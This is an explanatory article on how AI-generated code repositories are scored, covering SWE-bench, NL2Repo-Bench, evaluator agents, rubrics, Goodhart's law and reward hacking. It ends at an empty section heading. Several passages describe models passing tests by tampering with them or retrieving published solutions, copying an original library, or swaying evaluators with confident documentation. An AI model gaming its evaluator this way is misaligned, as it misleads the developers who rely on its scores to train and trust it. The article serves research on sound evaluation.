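# Reward hacking and saturation when AI agents evaluate generated code repositories

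## Why generated repositories are hard to score

Repository generation is the task of writing a complete software project from a written description, with no existing code to start from. A repository is the folder that holds the project's source files, tests, documentation, and the configuration that lets other people install it. AI systems now do this task well enough that researchers build benchmarks for it and train new models on the results. Both uses require scoring every finished repository, which is hard to do reliably.

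A specification, the document that describes what the software must do, might call for a Python library that handles durations. The library must turn the text "1h 30m" into 5,400 seconds, turn 5,400 seconds back into text, raise an error on invalid input, and install with Python's standard package manager. The generator is a coding agent, a language model that can edit files, run commands and read the output. It starts with the specification and an empty folder, and works until it declares the job finished. *NL2Repo-Bench* (Ding, Long and colleagues, 2025) sets agents the same kind of task for 104 real Python libraries.

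Programmers usually check code with unit tests, short programs that each call one piece of the code with a known input and compare the output with the right answer. For example, a test of a function that converts durations to seconds would feed in "1h 30m" and check that the result is 5,400. A generator that can read the tests can write code that passes them and does little else, so benchmark builders use hidden tests, which the generator cannot see while it works. A repository's unit-test score is the share of hidden tests it passes.

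Scoring errors matter more when the score is used for training. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts, each attempt receives a numerical reward, and training makes high-reward behaviour more likely. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning is a cruder method in which developers generate many outputs, keep those that score above a threshold, and train the model on them. Under either method, scoring errors distort what the model learns.

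### Repairing a repository and building one

The usual format for scoring work on whole repositories comes from repair tasks. For *SWE-bench*, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) collected about 90,000 pull requests (proposed code changes) from 12 popular Python projects on GitHub. They kept the merged ones that resolved a reported issue and changed the project's tests. Then they ran the tests before and after each change and kept only the changes that made at least one failing test pass, which left 2,294 tasks.

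In each task, the model receives the text of the issue and the codebase as it stood before the fix, and returns a patch, a file that specifies which lines to change. Two groups of tests decide the outcome. Fail-to-pass tests failed before the developers' own fix and passed after it, so they check whether the problem is gone. Pass-to-pass tests passed both before and after that fix, so they check that the patch hasn't broken anything else. A single failure in either group makes the task unresolved, so a partial fix gets no credit.

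Tests score SWE-bench fixes as well as they do because each fix is small enough for the tests to cover and most of the code around it already exists. The average codebase has 438,000 lines, and the average reference fix adds or removes 32.8 lines in 1.7 files. Function names, file layout and conventions all exist before the model starts, as do the older tests that check existing behaviour, a median of 51 per task. The fixes are small partly because of how tasks are selected. Kabir Khandpur, who built SWE-bench Multilingual (300 tasks in 9 programming languages), points out that a search for well-defined problems with unambiguous tests naturally turns up small changes. The median reference fix in that set is 10 lines.

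Even so, SWE-bench's tests can accept incorrect patches. *An Empirical Study on Failures in Automated Issue Solving* (2025) lists underspecified issues, misleading tests and fragile environments among the defects of the original benchmark. OpenAI responded to such defects with SWE-bench Verified, a selection of 500 tasks vetted by professional developers. Vetted tasks can still have incomplete tests, because SWE-bench runs only the test files that the project's developers changed, and those may not cover everything a patch can affect. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) describes a patch for the SymPy mathematics library that passes the tests but fails to raise an exception that the developers' fix raises correctly. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Scale AI, 2025) introduces 1,865 harder problems from 41 repositories. Some of the problems would take a professional hours or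 days, but the model still starts from working code that someone else wrote.

A repository built from scratch has no older tests to check it against. The specification for the duration library fixes its external behaviour but leaves the internal design open. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen team at Alibaba, 2026) gives two reasons why fixed tests fall short here. A suite that covers every feature and corner case easily runs to hundreds of tests, which is more than people can write by hand for each specification in a training set. Different implementations also have different corner cases, which a suite written beforehand cannot anticipate. For example, one implementation might parse durations with a pattern that fails on "1h30m" because there is no space, and another might add floating-point numbers and return slightly less than 5,400.

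Hidden tests can also fail working code, because a test must call something by name. If the test looks for a function called "parse_duration" and the generator named its function "to_seconds", the test fails even though the library works. Test writers can prevent this by putting the names in the specification. Ding and colleagues do this with documents that list the directory layout and describe every function and class the tests exercise. This keeps the scoring mechanical, but it requires a lot of annotation, takes some of the design work away from the generator, and depends on having a finished project to take the tests from.

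Scoring can therefore be given to an evaluator agent, a second AI agent that reads and runs the finished repository and scores it against the specification. Any language model that scores an output is a model judge, and an evaluator agent is a model judge that can also use tools. It can look up the function names the generator chose and write tests that use them. This takes computing time, whereas writing a test suite by hand takes human labour.

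Ding and colleagues object that evaluators built on language models introduce bias and obscure whether the code works, so they score with tests alone. The Qwen team partly concedes the point by checking its own evaluator against the original projects' test suites, which it treats as an approximate ground truth. But those suites are incomplete, and the evaluator is meant to catch what they miss, so when the two disagree, the tests may be partly at fault.

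### Three demands on a verifier

A verifier is anything that checks an output and returns a signal, such as a test suite, a model judge or a human reviewer. The Qwen team wants verifiers to be scalable, faithful and robust. Scalability means that developers can produce the signal cheaply enough for training. Faithfulness is how well the signal reflects what the user wanted rather than a narrow proxy for it. Robustness means that the judgements stay reliable on varied and adversarial inputs, even as the generator gets better at earning reward.

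The team claims that most existing approaches have two of three properties: scalability, faithfulness to intent, and robustness to exploitation. Unit tests are scalable and relatively robust, but they check only a small part of the intended behavior. Model judges are scalable and faithful, but a model can exploit them as it improves. Expert human review is faithful and robust, but there are too few experts for it to scale.

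The classification is a useful overview, but it rests on argument and experience rather than a head-to-head measurement of the three kinds of verifier. Calling unit tests "relatively robust" is generous, because the same paper describes models that passed them by retrieving the published solution or tampering with the tests. The paper also invokes Rice's theorem, a result in computability theory that no general procedure can decide any non-trivial property of what programs do. The theorem applies just as much to a repository with a 33-line patch in it, so it cannot explain why whole repositories are harder to check than repairs.

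The team describes its own evaluator agent as faithful, scalable and approximate. This description omits robustness, the property that training puts under strain.

### Reward hacking and Goodhart's law

Reward hacking means earning a high reward without doing the task that the reward should measure. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of the idea. Call a rule for choosing actions a policy, written π; a trained generator is one. Let J₁(π) be the true reward that the policy earns on average, and J₂(π) the proxy reward, the one that training actually uses. The two reward functions are hackable if there are two policies π and π′ such that

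J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

In words, the proxy ranks a pair of policies one way and the truth ranks them the other way.

Their example is a cleaning robot in a house with three rooms, each worth 1 to the owner when cleaned. If the proxy rewards only the attic, a robot that cleans the attic scores 1, while a robot that cleans the bedroom and the kitchen scores 0 for twice the useful work. That proxy is hackable. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom but ignores the kitchen is safe, because it never ranks two cleaning plans in strictly the opposite order from their true value. An incomplete reward is therefore sometimes harmless, but it is not obvious when just from inspecting it. For repositories, the proxy is the evaluation score (the evaluator's single overall mark, here on a scale up to 10), and the true value is the real quality of the software.

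Across all policies, including those that choose actions at random, two reward functions can be unhackable only if one of them is constant, and an agent can't learn anything from a constant reward. However, non-trivial unhackable pairs do exist for any finite set of policies.

The Qwen team cites a theorem by Skalse and colleagues to support its claim that reward hacking is "an inevitable consequence of sustained optimization towards an imperfect objective". The theorem proves only that there is a pair of policies in which the worse one scores higher on the proxy, not that training will move from the better policy to the worse. Skalse and colleagues call their definitions conservative and leave open whether a hackable proxy might be safe under limited optimisation. Experiments are needed to determine whether generators do hack their evaluators.

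The older name for this worry is Goodhart's law, usually stated as the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defines a Goodhart effect more precisely, as one that occurs when optimisation makes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy collapse. It separates four mechanisms, the simplest of which, called regressional, can occur without anyone misbehaving. If the measured score is M = G + noise, where G is the true quality, then selecting for high M selects both for high G and for noise that happens to raise the score. The paper holds that no inexact metric can avoid this effect.

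A worked case shows the size of the effect. Suppose that quality and noise are independent and normally distributed, that average quality is 5 and average noise is 0, and (ignoring the ends of the scale) that

E[G | M = m] = 5 + (m − 5) · σ_G² / (σ_G² + σ_noise²),

where the two σ² terms are the variances of quality and of noise. If those are equal, a repository with a score of 9 has an expected quality of 7. Half of its lead over the average is luck. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning, which keeps whatever clears a threshold, always takes in some of this luck.

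The extremal form of Goodhart's law arises when selection pushes into a region where the old relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. For example, an evaluator that sorted mediocre repositories correctly may missort very good ones. In the causal form, an intervention breaks the link between proxy and goal, as when a teacher alters grades, which changes the metric without improving what students have learned. The adversarial form involves a second agent with its own goals. It includes the "cobra effect", named after a supposed colonial bounty on dead cobras that led people to breed them. Training on an evaluator's scores is close to the adversarial form, since the developer rewards the generator for high scores and the generator may find an easier way to get them than writing better code.

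The damage from optimising a proxy depends on how wrong the proxy can be at its worst. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of the law, where optimising the measure further doesn't help the goal, from a strong form, where it harms the goal. They prove that the tail of the discrepancy between measure and goal determines which form applies, and that long tails favour the strong form. An evaluator that is often off by a point may therefore be a safer reward than one that is nearly always right but wildly wrong on rare repositories.

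### Evaluator error, shortcut and saturation

Three different things can go wrong with a score, and people run them together.

Suppose the evaluator reads the source of the duration library, finds a sensible-looking function for each requirement, and gives it 8 out of 10 without installing it, but the package does not install. This is a false positive, an error in which the evaluator accepts a faulty repository. The generator produced faulty code without trying to exploit the evaluator, and the remedy is a better evaluator.

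Suppose the generator finds a published library that does the same job, copies it into the folder and submits it. Every hidden test passes. The evaluator installs the package, tries it and gives it 10, which may be the right score for the code. But the generator took a shortcut, meaning that it earned the reward without doing the intended work. The Qwen team treats reward hacking as a special case of the false positive in which the agent actively exploits a leak, whereas an ordinary false positive arises passively from weak tests. The copied library fits the term "false positive" only loosely, since nothing in the repository is faulty. Even a careful reading of the finished code can't establish whether the agent took a shortcut, so a behaviour monitor has to check the steps the agent took.

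*AI Finds A Way* (2026) makes a related distinction between a flawed reward signal, which requires changing what earns reward, and a loosely constrained environment, which requires closing the gap that let the agent bypass the task. The copied library belongs to the second group. The paper describes this boundary as fuzzy, and evaluator errors do turn into shortcuts for the generator. If an evaluator never installs anything, a generator trained on its scores may learn to produce code that reads well but does not run. One way to distinguish an evaluator's errors from shortcuts the generator has learned is to have the same evaluator score repositories from a generator that never trained on its scores. If a mistake is equally common on those repositories, it is the evaluator's own.

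Saturation is a property of a set of scores, so it can't be detected from a single repository. Suppose four generators write duration libraries that pass 70, 80, 90 and 100 per cent of the hidden tests, and the evaluator gives each of them a 9. None of these marks is absurd on its own, and no generator has cheated. But the scores don't show which library is best, and reinforcement learning can't use four equal rewards to favour the better ones. Scores can also saturate at the bottom of the scale. The Qwen team notes that an evaluator that gives everything a low mark effectively stalls learning, even if every fault it lists is real.

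## How an evaluator agent scores a repository

The evaluator agent in *The Verification Horizon* receives the specification, the finished repository, and written instructions for evaluating it, and produces a report with two scores. The generator wrote everything in the repository, including the documentation and any tests. Evaluator designs differ in how much they rely on that material, whether they run the code, and the resources each score requires.

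### From specification to report

The evaluator first breaks the specification into a checklist of N requirements that it can verify. A checklist for the duration library might have ten items, including that "1h 30m" becomes 5,400 seconds, that invalid input raises an error, and that the package installs and other programs can import (load) it. A requirement missing from the list has no effect on the pass rate. Two runs may split the same specification differently, so 18 out of 20 in one run may not be equivalent to 9 out of 10 in another.

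Next, the evaluator checks the repository against each item and marks the item as passed or failed. In the Qwen team's first version, the evaluator only read the code. The team later had it write and run tests too, because reading alone let plausible but faulty code pass.

Then it writes the report. The checklist pass rate is

S_pass = (1/N) × (number of items passed).

The model chooses the evaluation score, S_eval, based on what it has found, without using a formula. Its instructions define 8 or above as passing quality overall. Some runs produce no usable score because they end without a report that software can parse.

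### Why one score is not enough

Suppose nine of the ten items concern the library's functions and the tenth concerns installing and importing it. The generator wrote every function correctly, but the package's top-level file tries to load a module that doesn't exist. The evaluator reads the functions, or runs their source files one at a time, and passes all nine items. Then it tries to import the package and gets an error. The pass rate is 0.9, even though nobody can use the library as delivered. Hidden tests would normally begin by importing the package, so the unit-test score would be 0.

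A second library might import properly and do everything except accept durations in weeks. Its pass rate would also be 0.9, but many users would never notice the fault. An overall score can separate the two libraries, for instance by giving the first a 1 and the second an 8. The Qwen team uses both scores because the items vary in importance, so a plain average of passes and failures may not reflect the quality of the whole.

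Weighting the items helps only a little. If the import item has a weight of 3 and the other nine have a weight of 1, the broken library still gets 9/12, or 0.75. Every other item depends on the import working, and an average can't represent that dependency. The checklist can record which items depend on which others, and the evaluator can count an item only if everything it depends on has passed. The broken library would then get 0 out of 10.

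The Qwen team leaves this to the model's judgement instead. This is more flexible because nobody has to map the dependencies in advance, but it is harder to audit. A developer can check nine passes and one failure against the code, but has no equivalent way to check why they amount to a 1 and not a 4. A good general impression can also raise the overall score without changing the result for any item. The team uses the overall score as its main signal because it generally followed unit-test scores more closely than the pass rate did, although the pass rate followed them more closely under some versions of the instructions. The pass rate is still useful for finding out what went wrong.

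### What the generator controls

Each step of the evaluation uses some material that the generator wrote and some that it did not. In the table below, an entry point is the file or command a user runs to start the program.

| Step | Generator controls | Generator does not control |
|---|---|---|
| Write the checklist | Nothing, if the evaluator uses only the specification | Specification, evaluator's instructions |
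| Find the relevant code | Layout, file and function names, entry points, documentation | How widely the evaluator searches |
| Check by reading | Code and comments | Checklist |
| Check by running | Program behaviour and output, installation settings, bundled tests | Tests the evaluator writes, the machine it starts with |
| Assign the scores | Nothing directly | Evaluator's model, scoring scale, passing mark |

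In principle, the checklist is the step best protected from the generator's influence, because the Qwen team defines it as a breakdown of the specification alone. But the same agent has access to both the specification and the repository, and if it reads the generator's documentation first, it may list the features that the generator chose to build. Writing the checklist before opening the repository would avoid this.

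Documentation and comments show an evaluator, as they show a programmer, where things are and what they are supposed to do, but they are only claims. A comment that reads "handles all edge cases" is no evidence that the function below it does, yet a language model reads the comment and the code as one stretch of text. Layout also affects the score. If the entry point leads to tidy, working code and the faults are in files the evaluator never opens, the score will be too high, even though nobody intended it.

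An evaluator that runs the code depends less on such claims, provided it writes its own tests. The generator cannot fit its code to tests written after it has finished. The repository's own tests are much weaker evidence, because a generator that misread the specification probably wrote tests with the same misreading, and they will all pass. The Qwen team nevertheless found that its evaluator sometimes ran the repository's tests instead of new ones. Even with new tests, the evaluator reads output produced by the generator's program, and the generator's settings determine what gets installed.

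The generator takes no direct part in the final step, but everything the evaluator has read is still in its context when it assigns scores. A misleading claim in the documentation can therefore affect the overall score, even if the evaluator read it much earlier. The pass rate is somewhat less vulnerable because the evaluator must judge each requirement separately.

None of this shows that generators exploit these inputs, but a generator could start doing so without access to the evaluator's instructions. If repositories with long, confident documentation tend to get higher scores, training on those scores will favour that kind of documentation.

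### Agent-as-a-Judge

Agents have been used to check other agents' software projects requirement by requirement since at least *Agent-as-a-Judge* (Zhuge, Zhao and colleagues, 2024). The paper introduced DevAI, a set of 55 small AI development tasks with 365 requirements in total, such as loading a dataset, training a model on it and saving a chart of the results. Each requirement lists the others it depends on. Three coding agents, all running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, attempted every task.

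As with the import problem, dependencies between requirements made a large difference to the results on real tasks. One of the agents, GPT-Pilot, met 44.8 per cent of the requirements when each one counted separately, but 29.0 per cent when a requirement counted only if its prerequisites were also met.

Three human experts also judged the outputs. They spent an estimated 58 hours working separately, and pairs of them disagreed on roughly 10 to 30 per cent of the requirements. They then spent another 28.5 hours debating until they reached a consensus. The agent judge agreed with that consensus about 90 per cent of the time, compared with about 70 per cent for a plain model judge. It took about two hours, 97.7 per cent less time than the experts, and cost 97.6 per cent less.

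Zhuge and colleagues conclude that the agent judge is as reliable as their human evaluators and may be more useful than an average evaluator working alone. The agreement figures need careful reading because most of the answers were "not met". With prerequisites counted, a judge that always answered "not met" would agree with the consensus on about 71 per cent of the requirements for each of the two better coding agents, and on 93 per cent for the third. The agents' saved outputs were also tiny compared with a software library, averaging between 11 and 273 lines of code per task, depending on the agent.

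Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic for agreement between two judges, corrects for lopsided answers. It is

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each judge uses each mark. The judge that always answers "not met" has a κ of 0 however high its raw agreement.

DevAI's judges had access to the files the coding agent left behind and to its trajectory, the record of the steps it took. The trajectory can expose a shortcut, but it also gives the judges more material from the agent, often including the agent's own explanation of why its work is correct.

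### Agentic Rubrics

A rubric is a list of criteria a judge uses to score an output. *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) uses one model to write the rubric and another to apply it. The tasks come from SWE-bench Verified, so the generator submits a patch to repair an existing codebase.

The first model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, explores the codebase as it stood before the repair. It can search files, read code and run commands, but it can't see the hidden tests, the developers' own fix or the project's version history. It then writes a rubric, usually of about 20 criteria, in four groups:

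- File change: whether the edits are small, in the right place and sufficient.
- Specification alignment: whether the patch does what the issue asked for.
- Integrity: whether the patch avoids cheating, such as weakening tests, and unnecessary upheaval.
- Runtime: whether the changed code should run and behave as intended.

Every criterion has a weight w of 1 (nice to have), 2 (important) or 3 (must have). The second model, GPT-5, receives only the problem statement, the rubric and the patch. It gives each criterion a mark s of 0 or 1, and the score is the weighted average

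S = Σ wᵢsᵢ / Σ wᵢ.

Nobody runs the patch at this stage. Raghavendra and colleagues also withhold the generator's trajectory from the grader, because earlier work had found that a generator's written reasoning can sway a verifier too much. The patch, including its comments, is therefore the only thing the grader sees that the generator controls.

To test the method, they had two generators each write 16 patches for all 500 problems and used the rubric score to pick one patch per problem. A problem counted as solved if the chosen patch passed the hidden tests. With the weaker generator, Qwen3-32B, picking at random solved 22.6 per cent of the problems, and a perfect selector, which picks a passing patch whenever there is one, would have solved 51.4 per cent. Picking by rubric score solved 40.6 per cent, which closed a little over 60 per cent of the gap between the two. With Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B,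 the figures were 39.6 per cent for random choice, 65.6 for the perfect selector and 54.2 for the rubric score. The best competing method, in which a model rated each patch directly without looking at the codebase, solved 37.1 and 50.2 per cent respectively.

Rubrics also beat tests that an agent wrote and ran, which solved 33.6 and 49.0 per cent. Raghavendra and colleagues explain this by noting that a generated test can fail to run cleanly or fail to separate good patches from bad ones. The result covers only tests written by a model, so it doesn't show that execution is unhelpful. A simple combination of the generated tests and the rubrics did better than either alone.

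Rubric scores also matched the hidden tests fairly well across all patches, with an ROC-AUC of 0.886. This means that a randomly chosen passing patch has a higher rubric score than a randomly chosen failing one about 89 per cent of the time. GPT-5 reviewed cases from 100 problems in which the rubric rejected a patch that the tests had accepted. It classed 54 per cent of the failed criteria as substantive, for example because the patch had missed the root cause, and the other 46 per cent as redundant, too prescriptive or otherwise mistaken. But GPT-5 had also done the original grading, so this is only weak evidence that rubrics catch what tests miss.

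Exploring the codebase improves the criteria. When the same model wrote rubrics without access to it, the share of problems solved was 4.0 percentage points lower with the weaker generator and 1.4 points lower with the stronger one. The researchers' blog post, *Agentic Rubrics* (2026), gives an example from an issue in the Django web framework. The criterion written with access to the codebase specifies the file to change, the interface to preserve and the edge case to handle, while the one written without access requires the patch to touch "the right code path". A grader can apply the first almost mechanically but must work out the answer for itself to apply the second.

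Specific criteria also make grading cheap. Writing a rubric costs about $0.25 per problem and grading a patch costs about $0.003, so scoring 16 patches costs $0.29 in total, compared with $0.52 for generated tests. Results depended only slightly on the grader. The patches GPT-5-mini chose solved 52.6 per cent of the problems, and those GPT-5 chose at its highest reasoning setting solved 55.0 per cent, each with a margin of about 2 points. Grading was also repeatable. When Raghavendra and colleagues had GPT-5 grade 100 of Sonnet's criteria five times each, only 2 per cent received differing marks.

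This method is harder to apply to repositories built from scratch. Its main strength is that the rubric writer can study code that the generator didn't write, and a new project starts with none. The writer could work from the specification alone, which is the weaker condition in the Django example, or explore the finished repository, but then the generator's choices would shape the criteria. An evaluator could still reuse one checklist for every repository built from the same specification. That would save money and make the pass rates comparable, but the evaluator would still have to explore and test each repository separately.

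### Agreement with people on whole projects

Among published evaluators that have been checked in detail against human marks, PRDJudge is the most similar to the Qwen evaluator. It is described in *Automatically Benchmarking LLM Code Agents through Agent-driven Annotation and Evaluation* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). PRDJudge judges 50 Python projects that coding agents build from requirement documents. It uses 1,258 criteria written in advance, each with a way to run the check and an expected result. Of these, 408 are unit tests, 732 run the program from the command line with prepared input, and 118 compare the files it produces with reference files. Coding agents drafted this material and people inspected it, which took about eight hours per project.

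PRDJudge runs each check and gives 2 for a pass, 1 if the code runs but the result is wrong, and 0 if it doesn't run. It matched the human mark exactly on 91.8 per cent of items for projects by coding agents whose work was in its training data, and on 92.7 per cent for projects by new agents. Fu and colleagues made PRDJudge by fine-tuning a mid-sized open model on 911 examples of sound evaluations. Before fine-tuning, the model matched people on only 55 per cent of the items from new agents. PRDJudge takes about 108 seconds per item, compared with more than 600 for a person. An average project has 25 items, so evaluating a repository takes about 45 minutes if the checks run one after another.

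PRDJudge has little need for the generator's documentation or bundled tests because its checks and expected results are fixed. But these checks rely on the code using specified names and commands. Fu and colleagues also tried letting the generators design their own interfaces, and PRDJudge adapted each check to fit. The generators ranked in roughly the same order, but their scores were closer together, and the researchers could not separate the generators' errors from PRDJudge's failures to adapt the checks. They concluded that fixed interfaces were more reliable. The agreement figures of over 90 per cent therefore don't apply to an evaluator that has to work out for itself how to call the code.

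*You Don't Know Until You Click* (2025) avoids the problem of function names by testing applications through their graphical interface. Its judge operates the running program much as a user would, and was up to 87 per cent accurate on a benchmark of 194 projects built from scratch. A judge that works only this way is hard to influence with comments or documentation, but it cannot test something like the duration library, which has no graphical interface.

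Agreement can also be high because the question is easy. *Trace2Eval* (2026) asked judges whether a coding agent's output was usable, meaning that it earned any grade above zero. Judge agents agreed with the settled human verdict 93.0 per cent of the time, and human judges 92.9 per cent. Two judges can agree completely on whether output is usable and still disagree about which of two working libraries is better, which a training signal has to get right.

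Letting a judge explore the repository freely doesn't guarantee accuracy either. *When Coding Agents Outpace Review* (2026) compares several judges on 750 verdicts about changes to mature company codebases. One judge searched the repository on its own, using a detailed acceptance contract that set out what counts as success. It agreed with the expert consensus 78.0 per cent of the time (κ = 0.726). A more structured process used the same contract but located the relevant evidence in a separate step and built the verdict from a checklist. It agreed with the consensus 95.2 per cent of the time (κ = 0.945). These results may not transfer to newly generated repositories, but the gap suggests that even a judge with precise criteria can go wrong when it has to decide for itself how to find the evidence and reach a verdict. An evaluator that starts from a new specification also has to write the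 criteria.

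## NL2Repo-Bench and the accuracy of evaluators

To measure an evaluator's accuracy, researchers need repositories whose quality they already roughly know. *NL2Repo-Bench* lets them estimate that quality because each of its 104 tasks comes with the tests that programmers wrote for a real library. Ding and colleagues built the benchmark to measure generators, and the Qwen team later used it to measure evaluators.

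### From a finished library to a task

Ding and colleagues derived specifications from finished Python libraries on GitHub. Each library had to have 300 to 120,000 lines of code, at least 10 stars (GitHub's bookmarks, a rough sign that other people use the code) and some activity in the past three years. It also had to come with tests for pytest, a common Python testing tool, and pass all of them. The largest groups in the final set are system tools (24 libraries) and data analysis (18).

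Annotators then wrote each specification from the library's code. A scanning program listed every class and function with its name, inputs and outputs, and the annotators described what each one does, sometimes starting from an AI tool's draft. Each specification also summarizes the project and lists the third-party packages it needs. The specifications average about 18,800 tokens, the word fragments that language models read, which would be roughly 14,000 words of English prose.

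Python experts checked these documents against the code. Ding and colleagues also ran coding agents on the tasks and had a senior engineer review the failures. Where a failure came from an ambiguous specification or a badly configured test environment, they fixed the task. They conclude that the model caused all the remaining failures. This kind of review can't establish that, but it does make these test suites match their specifications better than tests taken straight from GitHub would.

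The generator works alone, with no limit on the number of steps. When it stops, the original tests run in an isolated container that already has the library's dependencies. The benchmark score is the average unit-test score over all 104 tasks, so a half-working library earns partial credit, unlike a half-working patch in SWE-bench. Ding and colleagues also changed pytest's usual behaviour so that an error in loading one test file doesn't stop the other files from running.

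A unit-test score counts every test equally, so it reflects what the library's maintainers chose to test. If a library has 300 tests for its parser and 10 for everything else, a generator that gets only the parser right scores 97 per cent. An evaluator's low mark for this repository would contradict the test score but might well be correct.

### Scores from December 2025 to November 2026

The best score at release was 40.2 per cent, achieved by Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 running in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Ding and colleagues measured it themselves in December 2025. (The paper's abstract puts the strongest agents below 40 per cent, and the conference version of *NL2Repo-Bench* rounds the score to 40.) The same model scored 39.9 and 39.2 per cent in two other agent frameworks, so the software around the model made little difference. Library size mattered much more, with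 Sonnet 4.5 in Claude Code averaging 51.8 per cent on libraries of up to 1,500 lines and 25.1 per cent on those above 4,000.

Complete success, meaning passing every test for a library, was rare. Sonnet 4.5 in Claude Code achieved it for only three libraries, and the highest count for any model was five, by the older Claude Sonnet 4. Wang et al. (2026), in *CodeTeam*, ran several multi-agent workflows on an adapted version of the benchmark, with 520 attempts per workflow, and had no complete successes.

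A low score doesn't always mean bad code. OpenAI's GPT-5 averaged 21.7 per cent, but on 84.5 per cent of the tasks it never declared the job finished, and it often stopped to ask whether it should go on when nobody was there to answer. Other failures came from packages whose logic was sound but which would not import because the generator had arranged the files wrongly.

Ding and colleagues also ran Sonnet 4.5 in Claude Code with all the tests visible. Its average rose from 40.2 per cent with the tests hidden to 59.4 per cent, and the number of libraries it completed rose from 3 to 18. Some of this gain is ordinary debugging help, since a failing test shows the generator where to look. Some may come from the tests revealing requirements that the specification leaves out.

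Less than a year later, the reported scores were much higher. *From Repositories to Training Environments* (November 2026) lists Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 at 75.3 per cent, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 56.8 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max at 55.9. The paper mainly presents a method for training generators and includes these scores for comparison. Its authors ran their own models in Claude Code but do not say who measured the others.

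At least some of the figures look copied. The paper gives 38.5 for the preview version of DeepSeek V4 Pro and 48.9 for GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. DeepSeek gives the same two figures in the model card for its August 2026 release. The 55.9 for Qwen3.8-Max matches a figure on the blog of MindStudio, a software vendor. Separate runs of an agent on 104 long tasks would rarely agree to one decimal place. The 75.3 for Opus 5 may also come from a developer's announcement, but the paper gives no source for it.

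Copied figures can also be out of date. The November table includes only the preview of DeepSeek's V4 Pro, which scored 38.5, and not the August release, which scored 61.5. NVIDIA's page for the model also lists 61.5, but it reproduces DeepSeek's table and is not a second measurement. For Claude Opus 4.8, DeepSeek gives 69.7 and MindStudio gives 69.4.

| Model | Score (%) | Where the figure appears | Who measured it |
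|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 40.2 | *NL2Repo-Bench* | The benchmark's builders |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, preview | 38.5 | DeepSeek; *From Repositories to Training Environments* | Probably DeepSeek |
| GLM-5.2 | 48.9 | DeepSeek; *From Repositories to Training Environments* | Unclear |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 55.9 | MindStudio; *From Repositories to Training Environments* | Unclear |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, August | 61.5 | DeepSeek; NVIDIA | Probably DeepSeek |
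| Claude Opus 4.8 | 69.7 or 69.4 | DeepSeek; MindStudio | Unclear |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.3 | *From Repositories to Training Environments* | Unclear |

The test setups also differ. Z.ai's model card for *GLM 5.2 FP8* reports a test with a context limit of 400,000 tokens and an output limit of 48,000 tokens at a time. The card for its successor, *GLM 5.3*, raises these limits to 1 million and 64,000. The November paper used about 262,000 and 33,000 for its own models. Its table also lists Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro at 33.4, slightly below the 34.2 that Ding and colleagues measured for the earlier Gemini 3 Pro. The newer model may be no better at this task, or the two tests may have differed.

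The overall rise is still hard to doubt. DeepSeek had little reason to flatter a competitor, and its table puts Opus 4.8 nearly 30 points above the best result from 2025. But the figures can't support a ranking of models a few points apart, or a precise measure of how much Opus 5 improved on Sonnet 4.5.

One comparison in the November paper is more reliable because the researchers trained the model themselves. They fine-tuned a mid-sized Qwen model on successful attempts at 5,577 tasks like those in NL2Repo-Bench, all made from other repositories. Its NL2Repo-Bench score rose from 23.8 to 46.4, while its SWE-bench Verified score rose only from 65.8 to 72.2. Training a model to build repositories from specifications evidently raises its NL2Repo-Bench score a lot, so part of the rise in scores since 2025 may reflect developers training for this type of task.

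### Why network access matters

Every target in NL2Repo-Bench is a public library. A generator with network access could take the copied-library shortcut by finding the original and submitting it as its own work. The original is easy to identify because the specification gives the import names that the tests use. A faithful copy would score 100 per cent, since each library had to pass its own tests to get into the benchmark.

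The original setup leaves this possibility open, because Ding and colleagues let agents use any tool they had, including a web browser. But wholesale copying can't explain much of the 2025 results. Sonnet 4.5 got full marks on only three or four of the 104 libraries, depending on the framework, and an agent that copied freely would have got full marks on far more. Models that used the browser more also tended to score slightly lower, with a correlation of −0.26, but this is weak evidence because only six of the nine models used the browser at all, and an agent can download files without one. The November paper reports only an average for Opus 5, not the number of perfect scores, so the 75.3 can't be checked in the same way.

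In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen team tests its fine-tuned models with the network disabled, so they can't install packages or fetch repositories while they work. This blocks all downloads, so nobody has to judge which ones are legitimate. It also makes the task harder, even for a generator that would never have copied anything, because the generator can't read online documentation and can use only the packages already on the machine. Scores from this setup therefore aren't comparable with scores from the original one.

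Z.ai instead used fixed rules and a model judge to prevent unauthorised downloads for both *GLM 5.2 FP8* and *GLM 5.3*. These checks can allow legitimate installations, but they work only if they recognise every illegitimate one.

Neither safeguard stops a model from reproducing parts of the library's source code from memory if it read the code during training. *Zero2Repo* (2026), another benchmark for building repositories from scratch, removes public names and repository identifiers from its tasks before release. That should make the original library harder to look up or recall, although a model could still recognise a distinctive library from its behaviour.

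Other benchmarks set the task differently. *Zero2Repo* describes RepoZero (Zhang and colleagues, 2026) as a test of cross-language reproduction. The agent gets a description of a program's interface and must reproduce the program's behaviour in another language. Downloading the original would help less there, since the agent would still have to translate it. ProgramBench (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models can rebuild programs from scratch, and Z.ai ran GLM-5.2 on 200 of its tasks. *Zero2Repo* accepts or rejects a repository as a whole, whereas NL2Repo-Bench gives partial credit. This makes NL2Repo-Bench better suited to testing evaluators, because a pass-or-fail result can't show which of two imperfect repositories is better.

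### How the Qwen team tested evaluators

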